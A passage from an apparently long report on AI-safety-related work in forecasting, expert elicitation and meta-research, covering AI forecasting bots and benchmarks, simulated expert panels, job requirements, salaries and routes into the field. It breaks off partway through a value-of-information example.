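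Jobs may stay vacant despite hundreds of applicants because few are suitable, or because employers are bad at recognising those who are. The interviews support both explanations. One organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. But one candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, and hiring that slowly would leave any employer with vacancies. Most of the 18 job-seekers in the follow-up had contacted the interviewers after reading the first article, so people with frustrating experiences were probably more likely to take part.

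Hiring records would be better evidence than more interviews. If operations jobs stay open longer and are readvertised more often than research jobs, and still go unfilled when employers offer higher pay, the shortage is probably real. If operations jobs attract strong finalists whom employers turn down, training more people won't help much. Thomas-Walters has asked organisations for such data but hasn't seen any public test of whether the field lacks talent or lacks the capacity to absorb it.

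80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives a different reason for moving people out of research. It argues that even people who would make good researchers should consider recruiting, training or managing others, and says that many who left promising research or policy careers for such work did more good. This could be true even if these jobs have plenty of applicants, because the best candidates may currently be doing research. However, 80,000 Hours does this kind of work itself, and it has no comparison group either.

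### Effects on programmes and grants

The clearest changes so far are at ML4Good. A staff member said it had created an AI governance bootcamp, for people who don't want to become researchers, because it agreed with the criticism of research pipelines. Thomas-Walters' audit later prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good also said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

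MATS's admissions analysis found that CodeSignal, a standard coding test, predicted who got into MATS but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. It recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight from autumn 2026, which the summer process had already begun to do. It also warned that better selection alone was unlikely to raise the quality of fellows much, because mentors' average ratings had stayed nearly the same through four cohorts and a change of procedure.

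Grants that depended on a published evaluation are harder to find. AI Safety Camp reported Arb's preliminary estimate while its organisers were running out of money and asking small donors for another $21,000. The camp has never had a grant from a major funder. Kairos, which supports AI safety groups and training, raised $50 million after what it called a "shallow retrospective" of about 80 people. Thomas-Walters concludes that the best-funded programmes tend to publish the least detail. Kidd thinks that the camp commissioned an outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that well-funded programmes had less reason to commission one.

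Funders may know more than they publish. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact several times in detail and has probably done the same for other large grantees. He thinks its staff may understand AI safety better than an independent evaluator would. Critics replied that choosing good grants and measuring a programme's effect are different skills, and that outsiders cannot check an unpublished analysis. Coefficient Giving has said it is considering an internal project to set clearer standards for how applicants track their results.

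## How much of this work AI systems can do

Much of the work described so far is reading, estimating and sorting, which AI models now do quickly and cheaply. Forecasting is the easiest part to test, because researchers can give AI systems and people the same questions and score both against the same outcomes. There is less evidence on expert elicitation, and the evidence on literature reviews is mostly examples.

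### How an AI forecasting system works

Most AI forecasting systems, or bots, are programs built around general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT or Claude. The program gives the model a question, its resolution criteria and the date, then takes it through steps similar to a human forecaster's.

An AI forecasting system starts by searching for evidence. Cassi AI's system, one of the most accurate, breaks the question into smaller ones, writes search queries and discards irrelevant or outdated results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Using more than one source seems to help. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that prize-winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average, while the others used one.

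The model then looks for a base rate and adjusts it. Before giving a probability, Metaculus's basic bots have to state how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the question could resolve as yes and one way it could resolve as no. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so these bots forecast five times and combine the results. More elaborate systems combine models from different companies, because those models' errors are less alike.

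Finally, many developers recalibrate the result. Suppose that events a bot puts at 90% happen 80% of the time, and events it puts at 10% happen 20% of the time. A common correction, called Platt scaling, is

new odds = k × (old odds)^b

where the developer chooses k and b to fit the bot's past forecasts. Here k is 1 and b is about 0.63, which turns 90% into 80% and 70% into 63%. With a power above one, the same formula extremizes a forecast. On yes-or-no questions from two Metaculus tournaments, recalibration improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016.

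Some developers also cap their bots' forecasts, for example at 97%. Under a logarithmic score multiplied by 100, a bot that answers 97% instead of 99.9% scores 3 points lower when it is right and 340 points higher when it is wrong. The cap therefore improves the average score if such forecasts are wrong more than about once in 116 times, and a bot that misreads one news story can easily be wrong that often.

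Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of a system from the start-up FutureSearch. The blogger asked it how likely the rate of colds in the US was to halve by 2040. The system read 16 websites within two minutes and answered 7% after five. Its reasons included that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that the US lacks data good enough to show whether the rate had halved. A careful human forecaster would also have pointed out the data problem, but nobody will know for years whether 7% was a good answer.

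### Why past questions make a poor test

The quickest way to test a bot is to ask it about events that have already happened, which developers call backtesting. They can change the bot's instructions and rerun the same questions as often as they like, which wouldn't work with a person, who would remember the outcomes.

Tests on past events are vulnerable to leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the model. The model's training data may cover the event, or its search may return an article updated after the event. Instructing a model to forecast as if the outcome were unknown is not enough. In one experiment, a 52% gap in Brier scores remained between models given that instruction and models that had no information about the outcome.

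Even a little leakage can change the result of a close comparison. The AI system AIA Forecaster had a reported Brier score of 0.108 on past questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of the search results they checked. If the system was only as good as the superforecasters, knowing the answers to under 3% of the questions would have been enough to produce its lead. One question can involve many search results, so leaks in 1.65% of results could well affect that many questions.

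Recalibration can also make a comparison unfair. In 2024 the makers of a bot called 539 reported a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. But they had recalibrated only the bot's forecasts. Without that step the bot scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Another researcher could not reproduce the reported result on different questions.

### Bots against professional forecasters

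Asking about events that haven't happened yet removes the problem of leaked answers. Since 2024, Metaculus has run matches between ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, and the ten best bots. It picks the bots by their results on other questions, so a bot can't get onto the team by being lucky on the match questions. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts.

Metaculus combines each team's forecasts and compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

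100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of −20 means the bots gave the outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists all six matches. The interval for the latest match is calculated from its p-value.

| Match | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
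| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The professionals won the first four matches, although their win in late 2024 was not statistically significant. In 2026 their lead almost disappeared. The last two results are consistent with a small human lead, a tie or a small bot lead. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot in the summer match.

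Better models and better programs around them each explain part of the improvement. In the second quarter of 2025, a basic Metaculus bot with a single prompt came second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best such bot came 18th out of 173, behind bots that did more research.

Adding more bots to the team doesn't help. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten. Many of the extra bots were weak, and bots that use the same few language models probably make the same mistakes.

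In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The near-ties between bots and professionals came sooner, but the projection was for single models with a standard prompt, whereas the matches use a team of the best specialised bots. The professionals may also have used AI for their research, in which case the matches compare bots with AI-assisted forecasters.

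### The dispute over ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding new questions. Software generates half of them from data such as share prices and interest rates. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that, as of October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101 (lower is better). The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Linear extrapolation suggested that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

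In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity, four months before the central date. The institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, which is weaker than showing that they are equally good. For Google DeepMind's system the p-value was 0.14, so if the two were equally accurate, the superforecasters would still lead by at least the observed margin about one time in seven.

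The human scores are also old, since the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* says that the newest models have answered none of the questions the superforecasters answered. The institute corrects for how hard each set of questions was, but it acknowledges that this correction becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

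Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although they normally work in teams, which are more accurate. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend its superforecasters, but it had a fair point about early results. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a provisional leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did by April.

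The most damaging objection concerns the questions from prediction markets, for which ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August scored worse than the price itself, and none reliably beat it. Cassi AI's system and the median superforecast came closest to doing so.

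If that analysis is right, the ranking on market questions is weak evidence of whether people or AI have better judgement, because anyone could do about as well by copying the market price. Clients usually pay for forecasts on questions that have no market. Metaculus's matches are better evidence of parity because they use recent human forecasts on the same questions.

### One tournament win

On 5 September 2026 an AI won for the first time in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament open to people and bots. AIs also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. His bot beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them.

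The cup is weaker evidence than the matches. The world's best forecasters don't necessarily enter, and the scoring rewards whoever stays closest to the truth for longest. This gives a bot that answers every question immediately and updates after each news story an advantage over an equally skilled person with less time. In the spring 2026 cup, one of Metaculus's basic bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants. But it also came 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so nearly everyone it beat had skipped at least a quarter of them.

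Luck also affects the placings. If half of the serious contenders were AIs and everyone was equally skilled, an AI would win half the time, and AIs would take at least three of the top five places half the time. The result shows that AIs belong among the contenders, but not that they are better. An AI had also done well in the spring, when a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, still calls such placings "exhibition results".

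Stories about betting profits are harder to interpret. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That probably took some skill, but many people bet on Kalshi, and the press reports the biggest winners.

### Forecasts that AI safety needs

The cup covers four months, and most of its questions are not about AI. People in AI safety often want to know what a policy would do or what will happen in twenty years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, explains why success on ordinary questions may not carry over to questions like these.

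In the institute's tests in about 2025, AI did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. In 2026, its staff thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasting. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what a policy causes. For example, countries with strict AI laws might have more AI accidents because accidents lead governments to pass laws. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

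Forecasts about AI may be the hardest to delegate. Human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In early summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, which Astral Codex Ten counts as another underestimate. These errors may come from a single mistake about the pace of progress, as in the institute's 2022 tournament, but a bot that starts from historical base rates could keep repeating it.

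The institute's staff said that telling the bot to assume AI will advance quickly doesn't fix the problem, because the bot then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

### Language models as an expert panel

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced a whole Delphi panel with language models. They gave five copies of a model different roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and had another copy summarise the answers between rounds.

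Most quantities in a risk model have no known value, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on quantities whose values were known. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks and asked the models to estimate it from the other agents' results. On three benchmarks, the estimates of the two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average error was about five percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for always guessing the average.

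Leakage doesn't seem to explain this. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall results on one benchmark without any other information, the errors were about three to four times larger. But the task is easier than estimating a real risk. If a weaker agent solves 22.5% of the tasks and a stronger one solves 38%, then 30% is a sensible guess for an agent in between. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations on two of the three benchmarks became negative.

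The models were much worse at estimating their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Using such ranges in a risk simulation like SaferAI's would probably make the final estimate look more certain than it is.

Lorenz and Fritz also used AI models to repeat three studies originally done with human experts, including SaferAI's pilot on malware and its larger study of ransomware. In the pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human group by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The models agreed less with people about quantities with no upper limit. The table shows estimates from the ransomware study for the most capable AI it considered. The last row is the product of the first two.

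| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

An analyst who switched from GPT-5.1 to Claude Opus 4.1 would get an estimate of 19 times as many attacks. In the third study, on how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea, the two models' medians also differed, by a factor of 2.6 for the year 2300 under high warming. Disagreement was largest on the estimates where every panel, including the human one, was least certain, and where an analyst most needs help.

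Giving the copies different roles added little variety, so five copies of a model are closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts. In the ransomware study, first estimates from the same model in different roles were 2.4 points apart, and discussion reduced the gap to 0.5. First estimates from different models in the same role were 4.8 points apart, and discussion reduced the gap only to 4.4.

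Discussion also spread a mistake. The ransomware study asked for the average ransom when a victim pays, about $550,000. The briefing also said that 30% of victims pay, and four of the five copies of each model wrongly multiplied the two figures to get $165,000. The only copy of Claude Opus 4.1 that had read the question correctly cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after discussion showed that its estimate was an outlier. Lorenz and Fritz had human answers that showed something was wrong, and clearer wording fixed the problem. An organiser who used only language models might not have noticed it.

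### Why agreement with experts isn't accuracy

Two panels can agree because both are right or because both rely on the same information. Language models learn from what experts have written, and in these studies they also saw the same starting figures as the human experts. If a starting figure was poor, both panels could still agree by staying close to it.

The experts may also be wrong, as they were about how well novices with AI would do in the laboratory trial. A model that reproduced their forecasts perfectly would have been just as wrong. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat agreement with experts as supporting evidence, not proof. It would be more convincing if language models correctly predicted the results of several such trials before anyone knew them.

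The method is still useful because it is fast and cheap. Simulating SaferAI's two-hour workshop with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69, while a three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months. An organiser could use a simulated panel to find confusing questions before asking human experts, or rerun it when new evidence arrives to see which estimates might need revising.

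### AI as an assistant

In an experiment with 991 people, those who had an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts that were 24–28% more accurate. This is good evidence that AI can help ordinary forecasters, but that model is far behind current ones. The experiment also doesn't show whether a person with today's AI does better than the AI alone. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic told Hindustan Times that he consults his company's AI as he would another professional. He thinks human judgement still helps with forecasts several years ahead, though capable bots haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

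AI has made searching and sorting much cheaper for literature reviews. Lorenz and Fritz paid $11.81 to have a model label the reasoning in 1,862 written explanations, less than a cent each. Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one cup question. But faster reviews can still contain errors, and a language model may have invented the wrong titles on Arb Research's map. Someone still has to check a sample of the sources, and AI doesn't lower the cost of that person's time.

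### Which tasks still need people

Hindustan Times reports that a human superforecast can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch offers a forecast for a few dollars in ten minutes. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania used Autocast, a Metaculus tool that will forecast almost anything, to forecast whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Autocast makes such an estimate easy to get, but the tournaments provide almost no evidence that the estimate would be accurate.

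The effect on jobs is less clear than the effect on prices. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, FutureSearch's co-founder said of the company's own superforecaster that "he's not secure in his job". The co-founder has a commercial interest in that prediction, because FutureSearch sells AI forecasting. Cheaper forecasts could reduce demand for human forecasters, or they could lead organisations to ask many more questions and hire people to write and check them. Employment figures would be better evidence than either argument.

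Choosing questions probably still needs people, though AI can do part of it. Mantic's co-founder told Hürriyet Daily News that the most advanced models can write their own questions, and ForecastBench already generates many of its questions from templates. But a well-worded question can be useless to the person paying for the answer, which is why Good Judgment gets its topics from decision-makers. Tests of AI forecasters usually supply the questions, so they don't measure how well AI can choose them.

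One argument for using human experts is that people may trust them more. A minister might accept a risk estimate from a dozen respected virologists but not an equally accurate one from a dozen copies of a language model. Another is that experts may know things that nobody has written down. Both arguments are plausible, but the comparisons between human and simulated panels measured only their estimates and reasoning, not whether anyone trusted the panels.

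AI systems may be able to compete with human forecasters even in giving confidential advice. An organisation that won't send secrets to an AI company can run a model with downloadable parameters on its own computers. Two such models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the leading models on Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark tests. Mantic has already worked for the British government.

Clients may also want a person to take responsibility for a judgement. Good Judgment always involves people in its client work and says AI has not matched its superforecasters there, though it admits the sample is small. Even if AI became more accurate, a client might want someone who could defend the forecast before a parliamentary committee and whose reputation would suffer if it was careless.

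## Skills, hiring and ways in

Organisations were still hiring people for all three lines of work in 2025 and 2026, even though AI can now produce a forecast for a few dollars. Their job advertisements suggest that most of the work is designing studies, checking data and writing, with less forecasting than outsiders might expect.

### What employers ask for

An analyst at Metaculus mainly serves clients. Metaculus' *Analyst / Project Delivery Associate* (2025) describes someone who drafts proposals, writes forecasting questions and turns the answers into reports. Applicants need to be good at managing projects and writing, but Metaculus doesn't ask for a degree or a forecasting record. It requires much more of people who build models. Its undated advertisement *Quantitative Research Analyst AI Forecasting* lists strong mathematics, statistics and computing, and an understanding of causal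 inference.

Epoch AI's researchers collect data and look for trends. Its advertisement *Researcher / Senior Researcher* covers six teams, including one that studies data centres, one that tracks who owns the world's AI chips, and one that runs polls and randomised trials on how people use AI. Applicants should be able to make numerical estimates from limited information and write well, but they don't need credentials. Epoch AI also asked for strong coding skills in *Researcher*, an advertisement from April 2026, but doesn't in the six-team one, where a statistics background is optional for work on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Someone who can code will still find it much easier to clean a large dataset or run an experiment on a model.

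The Forecasting Research Institute divides its expert elicitation work between research analysts and data analysts. Research analysts help design surveys, turn complicated subjects into clear questions and write up the results, according to the institute's *Research Analyst and Senior Research Analyst*. Data analysts do the statistics, draw the charts and help design experiments, according to a listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*.

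In field meta-research, MATS has been looking for someone to evaluate its fellowship. MATS admits in *Impact Analyst* (2026) that its view of its impact is "still more qualitative than it should be". The analyst will collect data on fellows' careers, have a random sample of well-informed evaluators check it, and estimate how much one more fellow or mentor adds. MATS wants someone who understands selection effects and can write scripts or handle a database.

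Other jobs in meta-research need different skills. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, sought an *AI Safety Investigator* to grade AI companies for its twice-yearly AI Safety Index. It preferred candidates with a background in journalism, research or investigations, because the investigator has to build a network of current and former employees of the companies. Formal education seems to matter little at Arb Research. When Arb advertised in 2024, its staff included two people with doctorates, a superforecaster and two college dropouts.

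### Salaries, contracts and panel fees

The table gives yearly pay in US dollars for salaried jobs advertised in 2025 and 2026. The think-tank range comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager*. The consulting salary comes from a post by christian (2025), *Metaculus is Hiring a Head of Consulting Services*.

| Employer | Job | Pay | Place |
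|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Research associate to senior researcher | $61,000–130,000 | Remote |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Research or senior research analyst | $70,000–130,000 | Remote |
| Metaculus | Analyst | $90,000–140,000 | Remote |
| Future of Life Institute | AI safety investigator | $90,000–150,000 | Remote |
| Epoch AI | Researcher | $115,000–185,000 | Remote |
| MATS | Impact analyst | $140,000–185,000 | Mostly Berkeley |
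| AI Futures Project | Policy researcher | $150,000–200,000 | United States |
| Epoch AI | Senior researcher | $168,000–300,000 | Remote |
| Metaculus | Head of consulting | $200,000–250,000 plus equity | Remote |

The top of a salary range can mislead applicants. Metaculus expects to offer most analysts a salary in the lower half of its range, $115,000 or less. Higher salaries also go to people with more experience. 80,000 Hours lists the AI Futures Project's policy researcher role as a job for someone with five to nine years' experience. Metaculus wanted its head of consulting to have spent at least five years at a major or specialist quantitative consulting firm.

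Remote jobs can still have fixed hours. The Forecasting Research Institute expects analysts to be available from 11am to 3pm Eastern Time, which is 5pm to 9pm in Berlin. It can hire in most countries, but applicants must already have the right to work where they live.

Part-time contracts are easier to fit around a degree or another job, but the pay varies widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Research Assistant* role pays $20 an hour or more, preferably for at least ten hours a week. Assistants review literature, answer forecasters' questions and help run tournaments. The institute has also offered $20 an hour to content editors, who summarise forecasters' reasons and turn suggestions from expert interviews into questions that can be settled. At that rate, ten hours a week comes to about $10,000 a year and full-time work to about $40,000, while the institute's analyst salaries start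 at $70,000.

Experienced forecasters can earn much more on contract. *Hobbyist Statistical Forecaster AI Research Project* offers forecasters in the United States $105–140 an hour to document their reasoning, to help improve the predictions of an AI that may end up competing with them. A similar project expects 10 to 20 hours a week. Someone who worked those hours at those rates for 50 weeks would earn between $52,500 and $140,000, but contractors can't count on a project lasting that long.

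Paid panel work is usually a sideline and is unlikely to provide a newcomer with a living. Organisers invite specialists for the knowledge they have gained in another job, and the fees can be small. AI Impacts, for example, pays $50 for completing its survey.

### Work tests

Several employers ask applicants to do a sample of the work. Applicants for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Strategy Fellow* job, which includes explaining the institute's findings to policymakers, start with a one-hour test. Successful candidates then typically have a paid writing trial of 5 to 10 hours and three or four interviews. Applicants for research assistant jobs do a paid ten-hour test but have only one interview.

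These tests give people without an impressive CV a chance to show what they can do. Practice also helps, so an applicant who has already written twenty forecasting questions has an advantage. Applicants should check the rules on using AI first, because MATS forbids it in some parts of its application and encourages it in others.

### Routes in

80,000 Hours thinks people who want to develop new forecasting methods very likely need a doctorate in psychology or another behavioural science. It suggests working in a laboratory like Tetlock's, and asks readers whether they could get into a top-30 university and stay with one project for years. Many people in this research are affiliated with a university. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) has six authors, five of whom belong to the Forecasting Research Institute. Each of the five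 also has a post or affiliation at a university or the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

A doctorate makes much less sense for someone who wants governments to use existing methods. 80,000 Hours suggests starting in government or policy and learning the science on the side, because outsiders rarely know what an institution will accept. It also mentions consultancies such as the Behavioural Insights Team and Hypermind. A research associate's job at a think tank is another way to start, though it pays less than most of the jobs in the table.

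Other people start by publishing something useful, such as a count of safety papers at machine-learning conferences. Unlike a CV, a review or dataset of this kind shows an employer how the person who made it handles awkward cases. A public forecasting record can help in the same way but takes longer to build.

Fellowships and visiting posts suit people who need time and colleagues to develop their own ideas. The Forecasting Research Institute considers early-career generalists for its strategy fellowship. Forethought, which researches how society should handle rapid AI progress, takes visiting researchers as well as staff. For its *(Senior) Research Fellow* role, Forethought looks for people who have become obsessed with a project and done it well, preferably in research.

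80,000 Hours recommends forecasting as a career, based on what it calls a "medium-depth investigation", and says it may be the best way for someone well suited to it to do good. Its guide covers forecasting and institutional decisions in general, including nuclear and biological risks, and gives no figures for how many people who try this path succeed. 80,000 Hours discloses that it has received a grant from Coefficient Giving, one of the employers it recommends. The guide is a reasonable list of options to explore, but weak evidence of anyone's chances of finding work.

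### What a forecasting record predicts

Supporters of forecasting often point to good forecasters who went on to do important work. Joel Becker, once the top-ranked trader on the prediction market Manifold, joined METR and worked on its uplift studies. Eli Lifland helped write *AI 2027*. Peter Wildeford started Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and is now at IAPS. A lawyer with one of the best records on Metaculus says that without it he could never have worked with Epoch AI, for which he co-wrote a report on how fast robot production could grow.

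These examples don't show that good forecasters generally do well in other jobs, because people chose the examples after the forecasters had succeeded. Nobody lists the excellent forecasters who applied to METR and never heard back. Suppose three out of 300 people with outstanding records, or 1%, reach prominent positions. If 1% of equally educated people with the same interest in AI also do, an employer learns nothing extra from a forecasting record.

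Even a real difference could have several causes. The same intelligence and persistence may help with both forecasting and research. A good forecasting record may also help people get work, as the lawyer says it did for him, or forecasters may meet people who are hiring. A sceptic objected that the lawyer had used forecasting to get more forecasting work. He replied that most of his report was research and data collection. That is a fair answer, but his is only one case.

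People who have forecast well tend to keep forecasting well. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied two seasons of a geopolitical tournament and describe forecasting skill as a stable trait. The skill carries over less well between subjects. Yagudin, Grilo and Leech (2023), in *Good judgment*, a review for a talent fellowship, report a correlation of about 0.39 between people's calibration inside and outside their speciality, so calibration in one accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the other. A forecasting record is still probably better evidence than reputation, because the same review cites research showing that experts' rankings of one another are a poor guide to their performance.

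### Short tests for finding forecasters

Building a forecasting record takes a long time. According to Telling the Future, it takes about 100 questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and participants in the Good Judgment Project needed nine months to answer that many. The Forecasting Research Institute has therefore been looking for a test that would identify good forecasters in about an hour.

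Merkle and colleagues borrowed a method from university entrance exams that adjust their difficulty to each candidate. They treated whole tests of reasoning, such as number puzzles or reading graphs, as if each were one exam question. Leaving aside people who get the lowest or highest possible score, their model predicts a person's average score on a test as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(β + αθ))

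where θ is the person's ability, β is how easy the test is and α is how sharply it separates people of different ability. With α at 1 and β at 2, someone of average ability (θ = 0) should score 88%, someone one step better 95% and someone one step worse 73%. The test therefore tells weak candidates apart better than strong ones. A program can use this to give each person the tests that will reveal most about them, and skip the rest.

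The researchers first tried this on 170 people recruited through Facebook, who took 13 kinds of test and forecast 15 questions each. They then checked the results in a second study with more than 1,000 people, where scores on the selected tests were closely related to forecasting accuracy. Some of the tests are about errors forecasters need to avoid, such as feeling that 9 in 100 is more than 1 in 10 because nine is the bigger number.

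*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a preprint, combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. Scores on this one-hour test accounted for 75% of the variation in how accurately people forecast a wide variety of events. *Telling the Future* reports that in an earlier version, the reasoning tasks alone accounted for about 40%. Adding forecasting questions raised the figure to over 60%, but those questions took a month or more to resolve. The earlier version was also better at identifying the worst forecasters than at identifying the best.

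An employer could use such a test to decide whom to interview, but it would miss some of the best forecasters. Only two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. If 1,000 people applied and 20 were superforecasters, interviewing the top quarter would include about 13 of them and 237 others. That might be good enough, because people in the top 20% forecast about as accurately as superforecasters did.

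Neither study shows that high scorers are better at writing reports or managing clients, which most salaried jobs require. Employers could check whether scores predict job performance by giving every new analyst the test and comparing the results with supervisors' ratings a year later. Accuracy on ordinary questions also may not carry over to questions about AI. In a reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive said it was still hard to identify people who forecast AI accurately. The institute hopes to find some through its standing panel of experts.

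### Drawbacks

There are few jobs in this field. A 2025 copy of 80,000 Hours' page *Forecasting Research Institute* listed six openings at the institute. The AI Futures Project recently listed two, one of which was only an invitation to express interest. Epoch AI has paused hiring for its main benchmarking team until the end of 2026, although it still records applications. Applicants would therefore benefit from skills that other employers also need, such as statistics or policy writing.

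Many of these jobs also depend on the same few donors. *Forecasting is Way Overrated*, whose author was once Manifold's top-ranked forecaster, estimates that the effective altruism movement has given forecasting nearly $100 million, including tens of millions for the Forecasting Research Institute and millions a year for Metaculus. The figure is a rough sum of grants listed by Coefficient Giving, and the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, replied that it had never received the millions attributed to it. If Coefficient Giving cut its forecasting grants, several employers could cut jobs at once, leaving their staff with fewer places to apply. Metaculus's plan to earn more from consulting would reduce that risk for its own staff.

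Feedback is slow as well, especially on the questions that matter most. Suppose someone makes 20 forecasts about AI each year and half resolve within a year. Collecting 100 of these quick results would take ten years, and a forecast about 2045 might not resolve until after the forecaster retires. Elicitation researchers have a similar problem, because nobody may ever learn the true value of what their experts estimated. People who need regular proof that they are right will probably find this frustrating.

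### A small project in each line of work

To try forecasting, a reader could pick ten Metaculus questions about AI that resolve within three months, write down a probability and reasons for each before looking at anyone else's forecast, and update every week. They could then compare their final Brier score with the crowd's. Ten questions are far too few to measure skill, but they are enough to show whether someone still enjoys looking up base rates after several weeks. Someone more interested in data could spend two weeks examining one AI benchmark and write two pages on what a high score would mean. Epoch AI expects staff in its *Researcher, Benchmark Reviews* role to assess a new benchmark at least every two weeks.

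To practise elicitation, an organiser can ask six friends to estimate five numbers that will be public within a month, such as how many jobs the 80,000 Hours board will list on a given date. The organiser writes a one-page briefing, asks IDEA's four questions about each number, holds a discussion and collects second estimates in private. The organiser then converts the ranges to 80% confidence, at which level about 24 of the 30 should contain the right answer. The organiser will also learn which questions people misunderstood, and whether they can tolerate chasing people for answers.

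To try meta-research, a reader could choose a fellowship that published its participants' names two years ago and find out where 30 of them work now. They would first write down what counts as an AI safety job, then ask a friend to classify ten of the same people independently. If 18 work in the field, six don't and six can't be found, the share working in the field is between 60% and 80%. Most of the time will go on borderline cases, such as an engineer who spends one day a week on safety, and someone who finds those cases tedious would probably dislike the job.

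## Whether the work has changed decisions

People who take these jobs, and the donors who fund them, usually hope the work will help someone make a better decision. A forecast can have an excellent Brier score without changing any decision, though even an inaccurate forecast can draw attention to something important.

### What a forecast is worth

The value of a piece of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decision-maker has it beforehand. Suppose a funder can spend $10 million on a project that will produce $20 million in benefits if a certain event happens, and nothing if it doesn't. If the event has a 30% chance of happening, the expected benefit is $6 million, which is less than the cost, so the funder declines.

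With perfect foresight, the funder would pay for the project only when the event was going to happen, for a net gain of $10 million. The event would happen 30% of the time, so perfect foresight is worth $3 million. No forecast of this event can be worth more than that to this funder.

Suppose forecasters study the question and raise the probability from 30% to 40%. The expected benefit rises to $8 million, which is still below the cost, so the funder declines again. The new forecast may well be better than the old one, but it has no value for this decision, because only a probability above 50% would change the funder's mind.

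When the funder commissions a forecast, nobody knows what the answer will be. The table compares two imaginary, perfectly calibrated teams, each of which will give one of two answers.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible forecasts | 60% or 20% | 48% or 0% |
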